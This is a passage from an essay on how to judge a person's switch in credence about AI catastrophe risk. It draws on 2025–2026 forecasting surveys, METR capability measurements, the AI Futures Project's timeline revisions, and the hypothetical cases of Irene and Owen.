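The panel also predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

All of this could have happened without anyone changing her standards. Someone with a fixed rule for extrapolating from progress so far would also have moved her predicted dates earlier. Some respondents had answered one of the survey's questions nine months before, about how AI would rank among history's important technologies by 2040. On average, both experts and superforecasters raised their answers, but about three-quarters of those who answered both times moved by no more than one point on a ten-point scale, which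 looks more like a response to news than a change of standards.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often, and has explained why. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure later raised to about 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) moved their forecasts for full automation of coding more than a year earlier. They did so partly because METR's measurements were rising faster than they had thought, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, now thought AI could replace a company's programmers once it could handle one-year tasks, rather than three-year ones. It is hard to tell from outside whether he was applying a standard he already had or adopting a new one.

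In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation. They also began to use other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers. This is a clear case of revising a derived standard, because they criticised the method for failing to do what they had adopted it for.

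The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of an effect that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They are also trying to work out why their model was wrong. If a rival model had given the result a probability of 40%, someone who had thought the two models equally good would now favour the rival by at least ten to one.

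These revisions aren't independent evidence, though they can look like it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several people who reconsidered their forecasts after METR's report. Someone who trusts them can reasonably take the report more seriously. But if she reads the report herself and then counts each person's revision as further evidence, she will count the report several times.

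Narayanan (2026) stated in advance what might change his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says that his framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. He can now ask whether METR's report describes the beginning of such a discontinuity. Even if it clearly does, he wouldn't have to accept the AI Futures Project's picture of what follows, because he also says that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

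### What forecasting records could correct

Part of Irene's switch concerns derived standards, and she could test that part against a good record of past cases. If she discounted theoretical arguments because she thought they usually led people astray, she could check how often they have.

Suppose a historian studied 100 technologies, ten of which did serious harm, and found that critics had made convincing theoretical arguments beforehand that six of the ten harmful technologies and nine of the 90 harmless ones would be harmful. Such arguments would then be six times as common for harmful technologies as for harmless ones (60% versus 10%), which would support Irene's new norm. If critics had made them about 36 of the harmless technologies, they would be only 1.5 times as common (60% versus 40%), which would support her old norm. Either result would give Irene a reason she could have appreciated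 before the switch. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* proposes a related study of whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts.

Records are also evidence about whom to trust. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', so it should have increased Irene's trust in the experts on this sort of question.

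But people can disagree about what belongs in the record. In an exchange published by Second Thoughts, a critic of *AI 2027* objects that the 65% figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replies that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the prediction. If the critic thinks research speed-up is the right measure, METR's report should now count for a lot, because Lifland and colleagues calculate that it puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

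The choice of prior is closer to an ultimate standard. Irene's old prior came from comparing AI with other technologies, and her new one came from comparing it with new species. She can learn which comparison fits better in some respects, such as how quickly companies adopt AI or whether models pursue goals nobody gave them. But she still has to decide which similarities matter for an unprecedented event. The historian's record doesn't settle this, because it could only include harms from technologies that didn't kill everyone.

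One can even question the standard of giving a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats ignorance as the main source of uncertainty about AI risk and recommends methods that separate it from chance. Suppose you can see a star on one face of a die, and three other faces might also have stars. You could say that the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. If Irene couldn't choose between her old and new standards, she might likewise report a range from 1.5% to 40%. That would be candid, but it wouldn't settle whether she should spend her career on the problem.

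### Why a record on capabilities doesn't settle the risk

If the people who expect the fastest progress are right about AI capabilities year after year, Irene will have good reason to trust them about next year's models. It is less clear that she should also accept their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

The two groups in the 2023 study nearly agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Assuming that only such an AI could cause a catastrophe, we can divide each group's final estimate of the chance of catastrophe by its probability that the AI will exist. Given powerful AI, the chance of catastrophe is then about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. This calculation is rough, because it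 combines medians that may come from different people, but it shows that the groups would still have been far apart if both had been certain of getting powerful AI.

They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Evidence about the speed of progress can therefore matter to a sceptic by his own standards. One sceptic, James, said his view of the risk would change substantially if the question were about the 22nd century or later, since AI would have more time to become superintelligent and go wrong. If he became convinced that the AI abilities he expected in 2150 would arrive by 2030, he ought to raise his estimate of the risk this century without changing his standards.

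Other sceptics might not. Participants considered what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said they would think catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no net effect. Some took such growth to show that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a warning that dangerous AI was coming. So even with a perfect forecast of economic growth, participants would have revised their views in different directions. METR (2025) describes similar disagreement about what its measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply for society.

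In the survey where superforecasters brought their dates forward, 69.8% of them also expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Expecting rapid progress is compatible with expecting a good outcome.

The outcome won't provide much of a test either. If there has been no catastrophe by 2100, this will favour an estimate of 1.5% over one of 40% by a factor of only 1.6, since the two estimates imply probabilities of 98.5% and 60% for that result. A catastrophe might leave nobody to compare the estimates, though it would favour the higher one by about 27 to 1.

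The Forecasting Research Institute asks how much people should trust a group's forecast of the risk by 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030, but it does not answer the question. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Someone who trusted both equally would average these to about 1.7%. If she weighted them by the Olympiad result alone, she would give the experts a weight of 79%, and her estimate would rise to about 2.4%. But that assumes that people who are good at predicting AI's mathematical ability are equally good at predicting extinction. If the two skills are unrelated, her estimate should stay at 1.7%.

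### Judging a switch in either direction

Suppose Owen has made the opposite switch to Irene's. He worked for an AI safety organisation and had a credence of 40%. He then came to think that AI was more like earlier technologies and that he had been too impressed by theoretical arguments, and his credence is now 1.5%. An account of rational change should treat Owen and Irene the same way.

By their old standards, both were making a mistake. Each would have expected the switch to add about 0.15 to their Brier error, so neither had reason to want it unless it came with new evidence. If each had been deciding, as Ada was, whether to spend a year among people with the other view, the same calculation shows that Irene would have needed a 91% chance that the year would reveal the truth, and Owen only 38%. Irene's threshold was higher because she was closer to certainty. Someone who was 98.5% sure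 of catastrophe would need the same 91% chance to risk going down to 60%. A year among any group of people is very unlikely to reveal what will happen by 2100, so both would have stayed where they were.

Both now approve of what they did and can explain why their old standards had seemed to work. Irene can say that it was sensible to discount alarming theories about technologies that had no goals of their own, but that AI systems increasingly have them. Owen can say that his former colleagues were good at predicting what models would be able to do, but overlooked how slowly institutions change. But if Irene treats every safe year as a prelude to disaster, or Owen calls every new ability normal, their approval no longer depends on how things turn out. Narayanan's condition helps protect against this, as does the concerned participants' statement that they would worry less if METR found nothing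 by 2030.

If there is one correct credence given the evidence they share, it determines who improved. By the Brier score, Irene moved closer to it if it is above about 21%, and Owen did if it is below. An observer who thinks the correct credence is 5% will say that Owen became more reasonable and Irene less so, and one who thinks it is 50% will say the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, so observers on both sides should hesitate before attributing a convert's change of mind to a failure to think clearly.

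Tests they both accept can support part of each switch. If a historian's record showed that theoretical arguments deserve a likelihood ratio of 6, Irene could have gone from 1.5% to 5.7% with her old prior. If it showed that they deserve only 1.5, Owen could have gone from 40% to 14% with his. To justify the rest of each switch, they would need a reason to prefer one comparison for AI over the other. Evidence about how AI systems behave may eventually give them one, but the cruxes in the 2023 study suggest that any single finding will probably account for only a small part of the gap.

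A voluntarist would allow both switches, provided that Irene and Owen each had coherent beliefs and weren't defeating their own purposes. Still, Irene may have made friends who admire people for taking the danger seriously, and Owen may have found dread exhausting or taken a job whose pay depends on AI succeeding. None of this shows that either is wrong, but each has reason to check whether the change came from the evidence or from such influences.

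Irene and Owen also have less need to choose a belief than they might think. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Irene could have decided to work on AI safety while her credence was still 1.5%, and Owen could decide to keep working on it now.
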